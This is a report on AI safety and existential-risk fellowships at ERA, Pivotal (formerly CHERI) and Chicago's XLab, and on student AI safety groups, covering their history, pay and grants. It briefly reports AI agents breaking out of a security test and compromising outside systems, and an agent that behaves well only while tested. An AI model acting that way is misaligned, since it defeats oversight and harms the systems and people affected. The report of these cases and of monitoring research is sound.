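All of these scores come from participants, with no comparison group, and the organizers warned that fellows might remember the first and last events best. The score for research skills seems to me the most informative, because the programme exists to produce better researchers and ERA had no obvious reason to publicize a weak result.

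Later rounds had more of the networking that fellows had found lacking in 2023. In 2025 ERA held an AI policy event at the House of Lords and a networking event with a centre at RAND, the American policy research organization. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* followed in August, with university partners from Cambridge and Oxford.

### From five risks to AI

The 2023 speakers still covered nuclear war and climate change. Two of them, Paul Edwards and Rose Gottemoeller, also took part in SERI's work at Stanford. In 2024 ERA restricted the fellowship to AI safety and governance.

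In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, ERA gave mostly practical reasons for focusing on AI. It said Cambridge had exceptional AI talent, and ERA already had partners at the University, including the Krueger AI Safety Lab and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ERA's office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, so ERA could find mentors and research managers nearby. It said the success of its alumni mattered more. These reasons suggest that ERA would be good at AI work, but not that nuclear war or pandemics had become less dangerous. Students who wanted to study either now had one fewer place to go.

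Open Philanthropy's grants changed at the same time. Its January 2023 grant was for students researching existential risks in general, and its April 2024 grant was for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI. The grant descriptions don't establish whether ERA asked for AI funding because it had already changed its plans, or changed its plans because AI was easier to fund.

By 2026, ERA was also stressing urgency. In its call for winter 2027, it describes the next two to three years as possibly critical and cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of an internal security test at OpenAI and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

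Biosecurity has since returned in a narrower form. The 2025 recruitment pack included plans for a fellowship on AI and biosecurity in January 2026, but by June the job advert listed it as one of two summer fellowships, so it seems to have been delayed by about half a year. The suggested projects included testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, removing dangerous knowledge from models and adding safeguards to software for designing biological molecules. Pálya and Delaney's study of DNA screening would probably need an AI component to qualify.

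Three of the 16 research managers work on this fellowship. Six work on FASR, a residency on AI security and on hardware that could verify how people use AI chips. The other seven work on the main programme, the ERA:AI Fellowship.

### The three tracks

The ERA:AI Fellowship has tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety, each with 8 to 12 fellows. If several countries were considering a treaty to limit the most powerful AI systems, a governance fellow might study what would persuade them to sign. A technical governance fellow might work out how inspectors could check what a data centre was computing without learning its owner's trade secrets. A technical safety fellow would study the systems themselves, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or looking for ways to keep them under human control.

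One 2025 fellow worked on Deep Ignorance, a technical safety project that tested whether removing texts on dangerous biology from a freely downloadable model's training data makes the model harder to misuse. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, the fellow credits ERA with a "big counterfactual impact" on the project and on the plan for publicizing it. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led the fellow to focus on getting the work in front of leading AI companies. ERA chose which testimonials to publish, but this fellow at least describes a specific change.

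Jacob Davies, a former fellow who now manages research in technical AI governance, has studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether people can rely on the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer to catch bad behaviour. Jake Charnock, who was a fellow at both ERA and MATS before he became a research manager, has worked in AI governance on how leading AI companies manage risk. ERA's short biographies do not separate the two men's work as fellows from their later work, so they are a better guide to the subjects of the tracks than to how much a fellow can finish in ten weeks.

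### Selection and support

ERA now uses AI to help choose its fellows. According to its privacy policy, staff turn the skills and experience they think suggest an applicant will do well into a numerical marking scheme, then test it by marking a random sample of applications by hand. A large language model then scores all the applications, and staff check some of its scores at random. People make the final decisions, and applicants may have the right to ask for a human to review their score.

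This probably saves a small team a lot of reading. A low score could put staff off an unusual application, though ERA says it has a way to flag people who score badly but might still be suitable. It does not report how often the model and the staff agree.

After admission, a research manager helps each fellow define the project and then makes the final choice of mentor, though fellows can suggest people. ERA's mentors have come from the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. The research managers are active researchers, so they can comment on the content of projects close to their own field.

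According to the 2025 pack, a research manager might oversee up to 15 projects. ERA planned for 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, so each of the programme's seven managers would have four or five if all took part. That would leave much more time for each fellow, although some managers may be part-time.

Housing is the main benefit that ERA has cut. CERI gave its 2022 fellows college rooms, and ERA's website still offered to cover lodging in August 2026. In its FAQ for winter 2027, however, ERA says it does not provide or guarantee accommodation, part of the stipend is for rent, and staff will help fellows find places together. The FAQ is later and more specific than the website's offer, so applicants should expect to pay rent. Other benefits, such as visas and meals, remain.

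Fellows also have a compute budget for running AI models, which ERA calls "generous" without giving an amount. A community associate looks after their wellbeing and the social programme, which in 2025 included punting, pub trips and karaoke. The 2025 pack advertised a similar post at £40,320 to £45,320 a year, whose duties included responding to crises and setting up regular check-ins. The post is a serious commitment for a programme of this size, but many fellows are living in an unfamiliar city among people they have just met.

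### Dates and pay

ERA moved from one round a year to two in 2026:

| Round | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | 2 February to 27 March 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | 6 July to 11 September 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 26 March 2027 | 10 weeks |

The summer dates come from *ERA*, a listing on the website of C2D3, the data-science centre. A winter round suits graduates and professionals better than undergraduates, who have to arrange a break from their studies. ERA's recent calls also mention PhD students and people with experience in law, security or economics, whereas CERI particularly wanted undergraduates.

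A fellowship can quote its pay as a pro rata annual salary, which looks larger than the sum a fellow will receive. At £34,125 a year, for example, eight weeks' pay would be £5,250. ERA's own pages do not give this rate. The £10,000 stipend for winter 2027 is equivalent to £52,000 a year.

The stipend rose from £560 a week in 2022 to £1,000 in 2027, but the earlier fellows also had free rooms. If a room in Cambridge costs £200 a week, a 2027 fellow has £800 left, and inflation since 2022 accounts for part of the remaining £240 difference.

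### Grants and the cost of a fellow

Open Philanthropy has made at least four grants for the fellowship:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | nearly $750,000 | CERI's summer fellowship |
| January 2023 | £661,720 (about $823,000) | Fellowship on existential risks |
| April 2024 | £611,738 (about $768,000) | Summer fellowship on AI |
| 2025 | £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) | Two AI fellowships and a conference |

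The total is roughly $4.7 million. The 2022 amount comes from the EA Forum, and the 2023 and 2025 amounts come from Open Philanthropy's records of those two grants.

Two versions of Open Philanthropy's record give different figures for 2024. One gives £809,000, or about $832,814. The other, which Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* reproduces, gives £611,738, or about $767,585, with a note that the amount was updated in April 2025. The lower figure is the better one to use because it is the revised one and implies an exchange rate of about $1.25 to the pound, which is right for spring 2024. The higher figure implies a rate of only $1.03.

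The 2023 grant may have shrunk as well. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy's total support was about $1.75 million in December 2023, which would make the second grant about $1 million. That grant is now listed at $823,000, and its record is also marked as updated in April 2025.

The 2023 round gives the best estimate of cost because both the grant (£661,720) and the number of fellows (24) are known. That is about £27,600 per fellow, assuming ERA spent the whole grant on that round and had no other income for it. If the stipend was close to the previous year's £5,600, only about a fifth of the money reached fellows as cash. The rest would have gone on rooms, food, travel, the office and staff.

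Staff are expensive partly because they work much longer than the fellows. The 2025 pack listed research manager salaries of £62,000 to £75,000 a year, pro rata, for six months around an eight-week fellowship. One full-time manager would therefore cost £31,000 to £37,500 in pay, which is £2,100 to £2,500 per fellow with 15 fellows and £6,200 to £7,500 with five.

The 2025 grant suggests that the cost has stayed similar. If each of the two fellowships had 30 to 35 people, the number ERA planned for winter 2027, the cost would be about £27,000 to £31,000 per fellow. That figure includes the conference, so the fellowships alone would have cost somewhat less.

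## Switzerland: the fellowship that moved to London

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) began in 2021 as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. Its stated aim, reproduced in EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, was "to foster engagement from students, researchers and professors" in work on global catastrophic risks. CHERI's *Goals* (2021) presented it as the Swiss equivalent of initiatives in the United States and the United Kingdom. It was evidently modelled on SERI, which had a similar name and the same main activity, a summer research programme.

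Unlike SERI, CHERI did not belong to a university, so it had no popular course or nearby professors to draw on and had to find students and mentors itself. But it could recruit from every Swiss university, partly through their newsletters. In a comment on L Rudolf L's *Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows* (2022), a CHERI organizer said these newsletters had brought in most of the applicants who were new to research on existential risk. CHERI also recruited through personal messages, effective altruism chat groups and SERI's 2022 conference, but those mainly reach people who already know about the subject.

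### The first grant

The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the first summer with a $34,064 grant to Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. The grant was for a six-week programme with up to 10 students, or about $3,400 per student if every place was filled. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) includes guest manager Ozzie Gooen's reasoning for the grant.

Gooen was impressed by the surprising number of notable researchers EA Geneva had introduced to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. These researchers typically left Geneva, largely because longtermist organizations were elsewhere. He considered the grant fairly safe in one respect, because the group had run in-person events without notable problems and ten students seemed a manageable number.

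But nobody had run this programme before, and planning was still at an early stage. Some advisers had agreed to take part, but the fund backed the programme before Nederlof had found enough of them. Gooen used his write-up to invite volunteers. When a reader asked whether he meant mentors for the students or people to advise on strategy, he said he meant mainly mentors.

Gooen was more uncertain about the students. SERI and other programmes accepted applicants from anywhere, and he did not know how many promising students at Swiss universities would otherwise go without a programme. In the same report, Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, described a similar problem with funding PhDs. Most good candidates can get money elsewhere, so a funder's applicants are disproportionately people whom others have rejected.

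The shortage of other programmes made Gooen more optimistic. He thought the Future of Humanity Institute's summer programme, cancelled for 2021, had been good but too small. He did not expect the students' projects to be of much direct use, and thought they were more often a sign of better work to come. He thought a format that other cities with strong effective altruism groups could copy would be more valuable.

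In the same round, Gooen recommended $60,000 for SERI and called it "a fairly easy bet", because people close to the Stanford community had given him glowing reviews. CHERI had no such record, but its grant was about 2 per cent of the round's $1.65 million, so the fund could see what happened without risking much.

CHERI first invited students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, then opened the programme to people elsewhere in Europe. When a reader pointed this out, Gooen said his impression was that CHERI had changed its plan after the fund's decision, because global demand that summer was higher than expected.

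The fund then gave Effective Altruism Switzerland another $11,094 for four extra students, whom other summer programmes had referred to CHERI after running out of room. CHERI had told the students it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, explains the grant in the report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). She was unsure about the quality of such a new programme, but thought some students could learn from even a "somewhat structured environment" for research. She also worried that having some unpaid students would create an unhealthy dynamic in the group.

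So the competing programmes ended up sending students to CHERI. This does not quite answer Gooen's question, because he asked about promising students at Swiss universities and the extra demand was international. It does support his view that there were too few places that summer. A funder who had insisted on a track record would have left those four students without a place or without pay.

### Three summers in Switzerland

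The early projects were varied. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research* lists, among others, a 2021 post on how economists could help prevent pandemics and another from that year on the moral philosophy behind AI alignment. Benedikt Schmidt wrote about ambiguity aversion, people's tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. This tendency is relevant to existential risks because nobody knows the odds of most of them.

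Later posts covered ways to improve institutional decision-making, the risks of governing space badly, and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. Students could do almost all of this work with a laptop and a library, which suited a programme with no laboratories.

In 2022 CHERI was a partner in a second fellowship, PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. According to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, fellows from subjects such as evolutionary biology and linguistics would spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project connecting their field with AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund listed a $305,000 grant for PIBBSS under Effective Altruism Switzerland's name in December 2021, about nine times CHERI's first grant, although PIBBSS was longer and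 had a different purpose.

By 2023 CHERI's own fellowship had become more substantial. It ran in Geneva for eight weeks, from 3 July to 27 August, and offered a $5,500 stipend, free accommodation and help with travel. Fellows worked in a shared office at a policy hub and could use the UN library. CHERI particularly wanted governance projects because it had close links with policy organizations in the city, but it also expected several fellows to do technical work (CHERI, 2023).

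Applicants had to be studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree, or be starting or finishing one that year. They no longer needed any connection with Switzerland, and CHERI offered to help with short-stay visas. The first stage of the application took 1 to 1.5 hours, and those who passed it had a 20-minute interview. CHERI planned to decide within two weeks of the deadline and offered to decide sooner for applicants who needed it.

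Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $286,500 for the summer fellowship, apparently in 2023. That was more than six times what the Long-Term Future Fund had given for the 2021 programme.

CHERI does not seem to have published a review of its failures like the one ERA wrote about its 2023 round. The nearest equivalent is the 2022 survey, which combined CHERI's fellows with those from Stanford and Cambridge. On average, the fellows felt no more comfortable about pursuing a research project after the fellowship than before it, though many were already very comfortable, which left little room for improvement. Because the results are combined, they do not show whether CHERI did better or worse than the other two.

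### Why the fellowship left

CHERI was still using that name when it advertised for research managers in early 2024. That April it became Pivotal Research and announced that its fourth fellowship would run in London for nine weeks, from 1 July to 30 August. Nederlof stepped down as director and became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had been CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker, a former research manager at ERA, took over as co-directors.

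Pivotal Research (2024) said it changed its name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. The fellowship would focus on emerging technologies, with projects in technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It would have been a poorer fit for students who wanted to study nuclear war or climate change.

The announcement did not explain the choice of London, so a reader asked. He could see that fellows would meet more people there, but thought that the fellowship would become less distinct from ERA and MATS and that mainland Europe had fewer alternatives. Häberli largely agreed with these pros and cons. He said the main reason for the move was that Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. London had a larger one, especially around the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for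 AI safety researchers. Access to mentors mattered less, because he expected most meetings with them to be online wherever the fellows were.

Häberli also said that fellowships alone were a poor way to build a new research hub, since they are seasonal and cannot keep people for long. Staff jobs could be seasonal too. In the same spring, Pivotal Research advertised for an operations and community manager at £4,000 to £5,000 a month, but only until September.

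This is a setback for Gooen's hope that groups in other cities could copy the programme. He had already noticed that researchers left Geneva because the jobs were elsewhere, and three summers of fellowships had not changed that. Häberli's argument seems right for fellows who already want a career in the field, but weaker for the students who found CHERI through a university newsletter, some of whom might never have looked for a fellowship in London. Häberli said that only the fellowship had moved to Britain. He saw value in working outside the established centres, and said Pivotal was considering future projects there.

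### Pivotal in 2026

Since the move, Pivotal has gone from one round a year to three in 2026, each lasting nine weeks:

| Round | Dates | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 30 August | AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
| Winter 2025 | 3 February to 4 April | AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
| Summer 2025 | 30 June to 29 August | AI safety, AI governance, AI and biology |
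| Winter 2026 | 9 February to 10 April | AI safety and governance |
| Summer 2026 | 29 June to 28 August | AI safety and governance, AI and biology |
| Biodefence 2026 | 3 August to 2 October | Protection against biological threats |

The winter 2026 dates come from Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* (2025), a listing that shows Pivotal now looks for applicants as far away as Harvard. Pivotal also offered $100 in 2024 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate whom it then contacted, and by 2026 the reward was $1,000.

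Fellows no longer have to be students. The summer 2026 round was open to anyone aged 18 or over, and earlier fellows had ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals without degrees. The stipend was £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for those who did not live in London. Including the housing money, an ordinary fellow from outside London received about £890 a week, compared with £1,000 at ERA in winter 2027, where the stipend also has to cover rent. Pivotal also paid for travel, weekday meals and computing.

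Since 2025, Pivotal's applicants have chosen their mentors before applying. Häberli and Tilman (2025), in *Applications Open*, called this a "mentor-first" approach and contrasted it with selecting fellows first and matching them with mentors later. ERA still selects fellows first. Pivotal's method lets a mentor look for someone who suits a particular project, but a newcomer has to know enough about the field to choose a mentor.

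Pivotal accepts about 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a cohort of 25 implies more than 800 applications. Pivotal shortened its form in 2026 after working through a simple model of when an application is worth the effort. Most people should now need less than an hour for the main form, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. For an applicant who spends 75 minutes and has a 3 per cent chance, applying makes sense if a place is worth more than about 42 hours of their time (75 minutes divided by 0.03). This estimate excludes the later interviews and work task, which only shortlisted candidates face.

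After the nine-week fellowship, strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and desk space. Pivotal accepted about 90 per cent of extension requests in the winter 2026 cohort. Häberli, who posts on LessWrong as Tobias H, had earlier reported that about 70 per cent of recent fellows continued with an extension. He has since advertised a fellowship of more than 15 weeks starting on 18 January, presumably in 2027. ERA's winter round starts on the same day, so applicants accepted to both will have to choose.

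The biodefence fellowship brought back some of the biosecurity work that the main programme had dropped. Pivotal Research (2026) distinguishes biodefence, which protects people when prevention fails, from preventing outbreaks through measures such as laboratory safety. Biodefence includes early detection, protective equipment and medical treatments. Projects could also address mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Pivotal expected at least 20 fellows, did not require a background in biology, and wanted both researchers and people who could run things.

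Pivotal started the fellowship partly because it expected advances in AI to increase biological risks for a time. It also thought biodefence was so short of people that a single cohort could matter a great deal. One of the mentors works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, so at least one fellow may get to know someone there. Pivotal describes the fellowship as fully funded but does not name the funder in its announcement.

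### What Pivotal reports about its alumni

By April 2026 Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including the three in Switzerland. The cohorts averaged about 18 people, fewer than the current 25. Pivotal reports that alumni have gone on to work at the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the research organization GovAI, among others. Some have started doctorates at universities including Oxford and Stanford, and a few have founded organizations, such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact.

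Häberli and colleagues do not say how many people went to each place, or how many left the field. Their list includes Anthropic's fellowship, which is another training programme rather than a permanent job. Christopher Clay compiled profiles of more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including Pivotal's, and found that over 10 per cent later did another fellowship.

Fellows rated the programme's quality 8.8 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it 9.1. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less, was 64. Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and do not measure the impact of research. The alumni total combines students who spent six weeks on a first project in 2021 with people admitted to do AI safety research at a 3 per cent acceptance rate, so good results for the second group would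 be weak evidence of what CHERI did for the first.

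## Chicago: a student summer school that became a university laboratory

CHERI left Switzerland because so few people there worked on catastrophic risks. A summer school at the University of Chicago, advertised on a student group's website, instead stayed and gained a professor, paid staff and a place in a physics institute. It has run a fellowship every summer since 2022 and is now called the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab.

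### A class and a summer school

Chicago, like Stanford, started with a class. In spring 2021, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" online to more than 75 undergraduates, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*. They had designed the class before COVID-19 and had to quickly add material on the pandemic. Holz helped lead the science board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, and the class started from the *Bulletin*'s main concerns: nuclear war, climate change and disinformation.

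Each session had a guest speaker, and the assignments included Albert Camus's *The Plague* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*. For the final project, students made "one modest object that belongs to this future world", such as a recipe for clean water. Stanford's term-long project prepared students better for research, but Holz mainly wanted his students to stop taking civilization for granted. He worried about how to inform them "without leaving them despondent".

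He also used the class to try out ideas for a laboratory where students could learn about these risks and how to reduce them, whatever career they chose. The magazine described the laboratory as still being planned. Its article seems to date from early 2023, because it gives the Doomsday Clock's setting for that year.

By then the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a summer programme, already had a page on the website of the university's student effective altruism group. It offered 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research to undergraduates and graduate students who wanted to reduce existential risks from AI and biotechnology and inform government policy on them. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $207,000 over 18 months for the school. The grant went to the university, so the school depended on the university's administration even before it became a laboratory.

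The new name was in use by April 2023, when *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023) invited people to apply to XLab and counted the previous summer's fellows as XLab's own. *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* (2023), from the funder Good Ventures, describes the laboratory only as a summer fellowship "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk", while Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) credits Holz with founding it. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the summer school already had fellows when Holz, a professor, brought a larger plan. It is unclear whether Holz approached the summer school's organizers or they approached him.

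### A home in physics

XLab is part of the Enrico Fermi Institute, in the university's Physical Sciences Division. This is probably because of Holz, since most of the laboratory's subjects have little to do with physics. The podcast *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (Frazier, Holz and Patja, 2024) introduces him as a professor of physics, astronomy and astrophysics, the founding director of XLab, and the chair of the *Bulletin*'s board.

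Holz told Physics Today that physicists have a moral responsibility to deal with the dangers that scientific advances create. He also thinks cosmologists, who know how large and old the universe is, may have an unusual view of humanity's fragility. Other cosmologists seem to agree. Martin Rees co-founded CSER at Cambridge, and Max Tegmark started the Future of Life Institute, a charity that helps fund XLab.

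The University of Chicago's job adverts give some idea of how the laboratory has grown. *XLab Project Coordinator*, an early advert, describes XLab as a "new initiative" and lists the job under the institute's "Faculty Support". What seems to be a later advert, for a project associate, gives XLab its own heading and mentions a financial administrator and separate managers for individual programmes. The associate would earn $33 to $40 an hour, or roughly $64,000 to $78,000 over a full year, with health insurance and a pension. But grants pay for the post, and the university expected it to continue only "as long as funding allows".

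One of the newer programmes, on nuclear risk, has little to do with training students. The University of Chicago's *XLab Nuclear Program Lead* offers $72,000 to $83,500 a year for a job that combines research, events and public communication. The programme had earlier organized an assembly of Nobel laureates, who issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war.

### From beginners to specialists

By 2023 the fellowship had gone from 12 weeks to 10. It has since paid more and become more demanding:

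| Summer | Subjects | Applicants sought | Stipend, with free housing and meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear safety, extreme climate change | Students with any level of experience | $7,000 |
| 2024 | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, "risk multipliers" | Students with any level of experience | $7,500 |
| 2025 | The same as in 2024 | Undergraduate and graduate students | $7,500 |
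| 2026 | AI safety and security, nuclear security, or both | Students and early-career researchers committed to these fields | $10,000 |

In 2023, XLab presented the fellowship as a chance to try research or explore existential risk for the first time. Applicants did not need a finished proposal. XLab asked them to spend no more than an hour and a half on the form, then interviewed promising applicants for 30 minutes. It expected to fund 10 to 20 people, with at least half working on AI.

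The 2024 call, *Applications Open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, still invited applicants from any discipline, although the application now took about two and a half hours to complete. XLab reported that some earlier fellows had known little about the subject or research and had been "extremely successful nonetheless". The 2025 call, *Call for Applications XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, asked for "solution-oriented" research on threats to global security.

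The biology student who took a course because it fitted her timetable would have suited the 2023 round but struggled to get into the 2026 one. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, the ideal 2026 fellow had already shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security, knew the field's open questions and could work independently. XLab expected anyone proposing a technical project to have completed ARENA, a course in the engineering skills needed for AI safety research, or something similar.

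XLab argued that the literature on AI safety is shallow enough for a dedicated junior researcher to reach its frontier in months. XLab has an interest in believing this because it runs a ten-week fellowship, but the belief also helps explain why it now wants people who have already spent some of those months studying. It also said that researchers had neglected what happens after nuclear weapons explode, including nuclear winter and civil defence, and it thought very few people knew enough about both AI and nuclear security to study how they affect each other.

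This fits Holz's view that the danger from AI is usually "AI plus something else", such as AI in nuclear command. It fits less well with another of his remarks to Physics Today, that XLab's students want to be broadly informed and dislike having to pick a single threat. The 2026 call leaves out biosecurity, one of the summer school's two original subjects. ERA and Pivotal also narrowed their main fellowships towards AI, but Chicago kept nuclear weapons, the subject on which its director is best connected.

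### Supervision and projects

The 2023 fellows worked alone or in teams, each with a mentor, either a professor or an existential-risk researcher. Staff and mentors helped them find and narrow a question. The weekly programme included group dinners, workshops and peer review among the fellows.

By 2026 the fellows had to do more of this themselves. They chose a question, justified its importance and picked the methods. A research manager met them regularly and staff helped them look for an expert adviser, but finding one was their responsibility. Unlike SERI's first applicants, they had a place before they started writing to experts. XLab describes the fellowship as practice for leading a research programme, and approaching strangers for advice is part of that job. But a fellow whose first choices do not reply could lose one or two of their ten weeks.

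Fellows must finish with a substantial piece of writing, such as a journal article, a workshop submission or a white paper. In 2024 XLab also accepted literature reviews from less experienced fellows. The examples it gave that year of work it wanted ranged from cryptography for DNA screening to *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*.

Past fellows have worked on deterring an Iran capable of making nuclear weapons, the climate effects of a nuclear winter, monitoring pandemics through wastewater, and situational awareness and deception in AI agents. Wastewater can reveal an outbreak early because infected people shed traces of a pathogen before many of them see a doctor. An AI agent that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only during the test, which would then reveal little about its behaviour afterwards. Physics Today lists these topics without any findings,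 so they are better evidence of the fellowship's range than of its quality.

XLab published comments from the 2023 fellows in its next call, and they are more about the experience than the research. One fellow had planned to write a governance report because they lacked confidence in technical work, but did a technical project instead and finished it knowing which skills to build next. Another found working alongside other technical fellows much better than learning alone. XLab naturally chose favourable comments, but far more of them are about the other fellows than about mentors.

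Holz says more than 100 students have taken part since 2022. That averages more than 20 a year, even if the total includes the summer of 2026. XLab planned for 10 to 20 students in 2023 and 15 to 20 in 2026, so the first round may have been large, or some years may have exceeded the plan.

### The split grant

Open Philanthropy has supported the fellowship in every year from 2022 to 2025, and the Future of Life Institute made one large grant:

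| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | University of Chicago | $207,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | University of Chicago | $285,000 |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | University of Chicago | $380,000 |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | University of Chicago | $301,800 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | University of Chicago | $244,728 |
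| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $136,072 |

The 2024 amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)* (2024). Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) confirms the $380,800 total for 2025 and the university's share, and BERI's amount is the difference between the two. The Future of Life Institute's $380,000 was a separate grant from two years earlier.

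Open Philanthropy's total rose by 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but the amount for the university fell by 19 per cent. So some of the money that would previously have gone through the university probably went through BERI instead.

Open Philanthropy gave the same purpose for both grants, to support the laboratory and its summer fellowship, and did not say which costs each recipient would cover. BERI's part was most likely for stipends. At $7,500 each, $136,072 would pay 18 fellows, which is within XLab's usual range, and Open Philanthropy had already paid SERI's stipends through BERI. The university's part would then have covered what a university supplies itself, such as staff, dormitory rooms and meals. However, BERI also provides other services, and a mixture of costs could easily add up to the same sum.

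The two parts together come to about $21,000 for each of the 18 fellows, well below the cost per fellow of ERA's shorter 2023 round. The comparison is rough because the Future of Life Institute's grant was also partly for the fellowship, and XLab may still have been spending it.

### What the university made possible

Future of Life Institute's grant description, *The University of Chicago* (2023), most clearly states what XLab hoped to gain from being in a university. The grant was for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer programme. Together these were meant to lead to a minor (a secondary subject within a degree) in Existential Risk Studies, run by a body with active faculty research groups. A student club cannot appoint a postdoctoral researcher or award credit towards a degree.

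In 2026 every fellow got a place in a university dormitory, a full meal plan, money for weekday lunches and a desk on campus. Technical fellows also had $4,000 each for computing.

Progress on teaching has been slower. In June 2026, three years after the Future of Life Institute's grant, Physics Today mentioned only one class, "Are We Doomed?", and XLab was still planning to offer a degree "eventually". Holz ultimately wants to create a new academic discipline. CSER, an older university center, started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025 with about 30 students and plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027.

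XLab has not said publicly that it gave anything up by joining the university, but its calls require fellows to have permission to work in the United States. XLab cannot sponsor visas, while ERA, which is not backed by a university, can. International students already at American universities are eligible, which may be how Holz's fellows come "from across the globe". The restriction may predate the move, since the Chicago School's grant also went through the university.

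The move also changed the students' role. Their group had once listed a summer school on its own website, but by 2026 students were applying to a selective programme run by university staff. That summer XLab also ran the Second Look Fellowship, which was looking for a full-time co-founder. XLab supports undergraduate and graduate research throughout the year. Jo Jiao, an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy, helped to start a newer XLab AI safety group that hosts speakers, runs research groups and offers an introductory fellowship.

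## Student-run AI safety groups and the dispute over recruiting students

Chicago's new AI safety group does much the same things as older groups at Stanford, Harvard and MIT. Students run these groups alongside their degrees, and many newcomers to AI safety first learn about it there. The groups call their reading courses "fellowships", which is confusing because participants are unpaid and spend only a few hours a week on them.

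### What a group does in a term

MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week reading course in sections of about 10 students. A facilitator, usually an experienced member of the group, leads each section. The students discuss how fast AI is developing, the evidence that systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, how this could cause harm, what researchers and governments might do about it, and careers in AI safety.

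Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs two courses. The technical one is for people who already know the basics of machine learning, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, and was taking applications for spring 2026. The policy course doesn't require that background. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* lists questions such as how legal liability could make developers more careful, and how a pause in AI development compares with American dominance or international cooperation. The course is meant to introduce students to the risks of advanced AI, but they can disagree a good deal about how to address them.

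The workload is light. According to AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, the in-person sections in summer 2025 met for two hours over lunch or dinner and did the reading during the meeting. Eight such meetings total 16 hours, less than half a week of a full-time research fellowship.

Students who want to continue can apply for membership. AISST gives its members a 24-hour office, an online workspace for discussing papers and jobs, and a weekend workshop in the woods each semester. It runs the workshops jointly with MIT AI Alignment, and most of the students who attend are members or have recently finished a course. CAIAC, a similar group at Columbia, attended the April 2025 workshop, where the speakers included two professors as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Students at these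 workshops can spend a weekend with people who might later hire them, without first writing a proposal or finding a mentor.

Some members also do research. Soon after it began, the Harvard group looked for outside researchers it could pay to advise projects by one to three students. Such a project can give a student work to show when applying to MATS or ERA.

The Harvard group, AISST, started in spring 2022 and had more than 15 active members within about three months. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2023 that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students in its course. AISST has since reported around 95 members, from Harvard College and graduate schools including law, business and government. That figure probably dates from before mid-2025, since AISST's membership notice uses the old name of the US AI Safety Institute. At Stanford, about 100 students had completed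 Stanford AI Alignment's introductory and intermediate discussions by July 2023.

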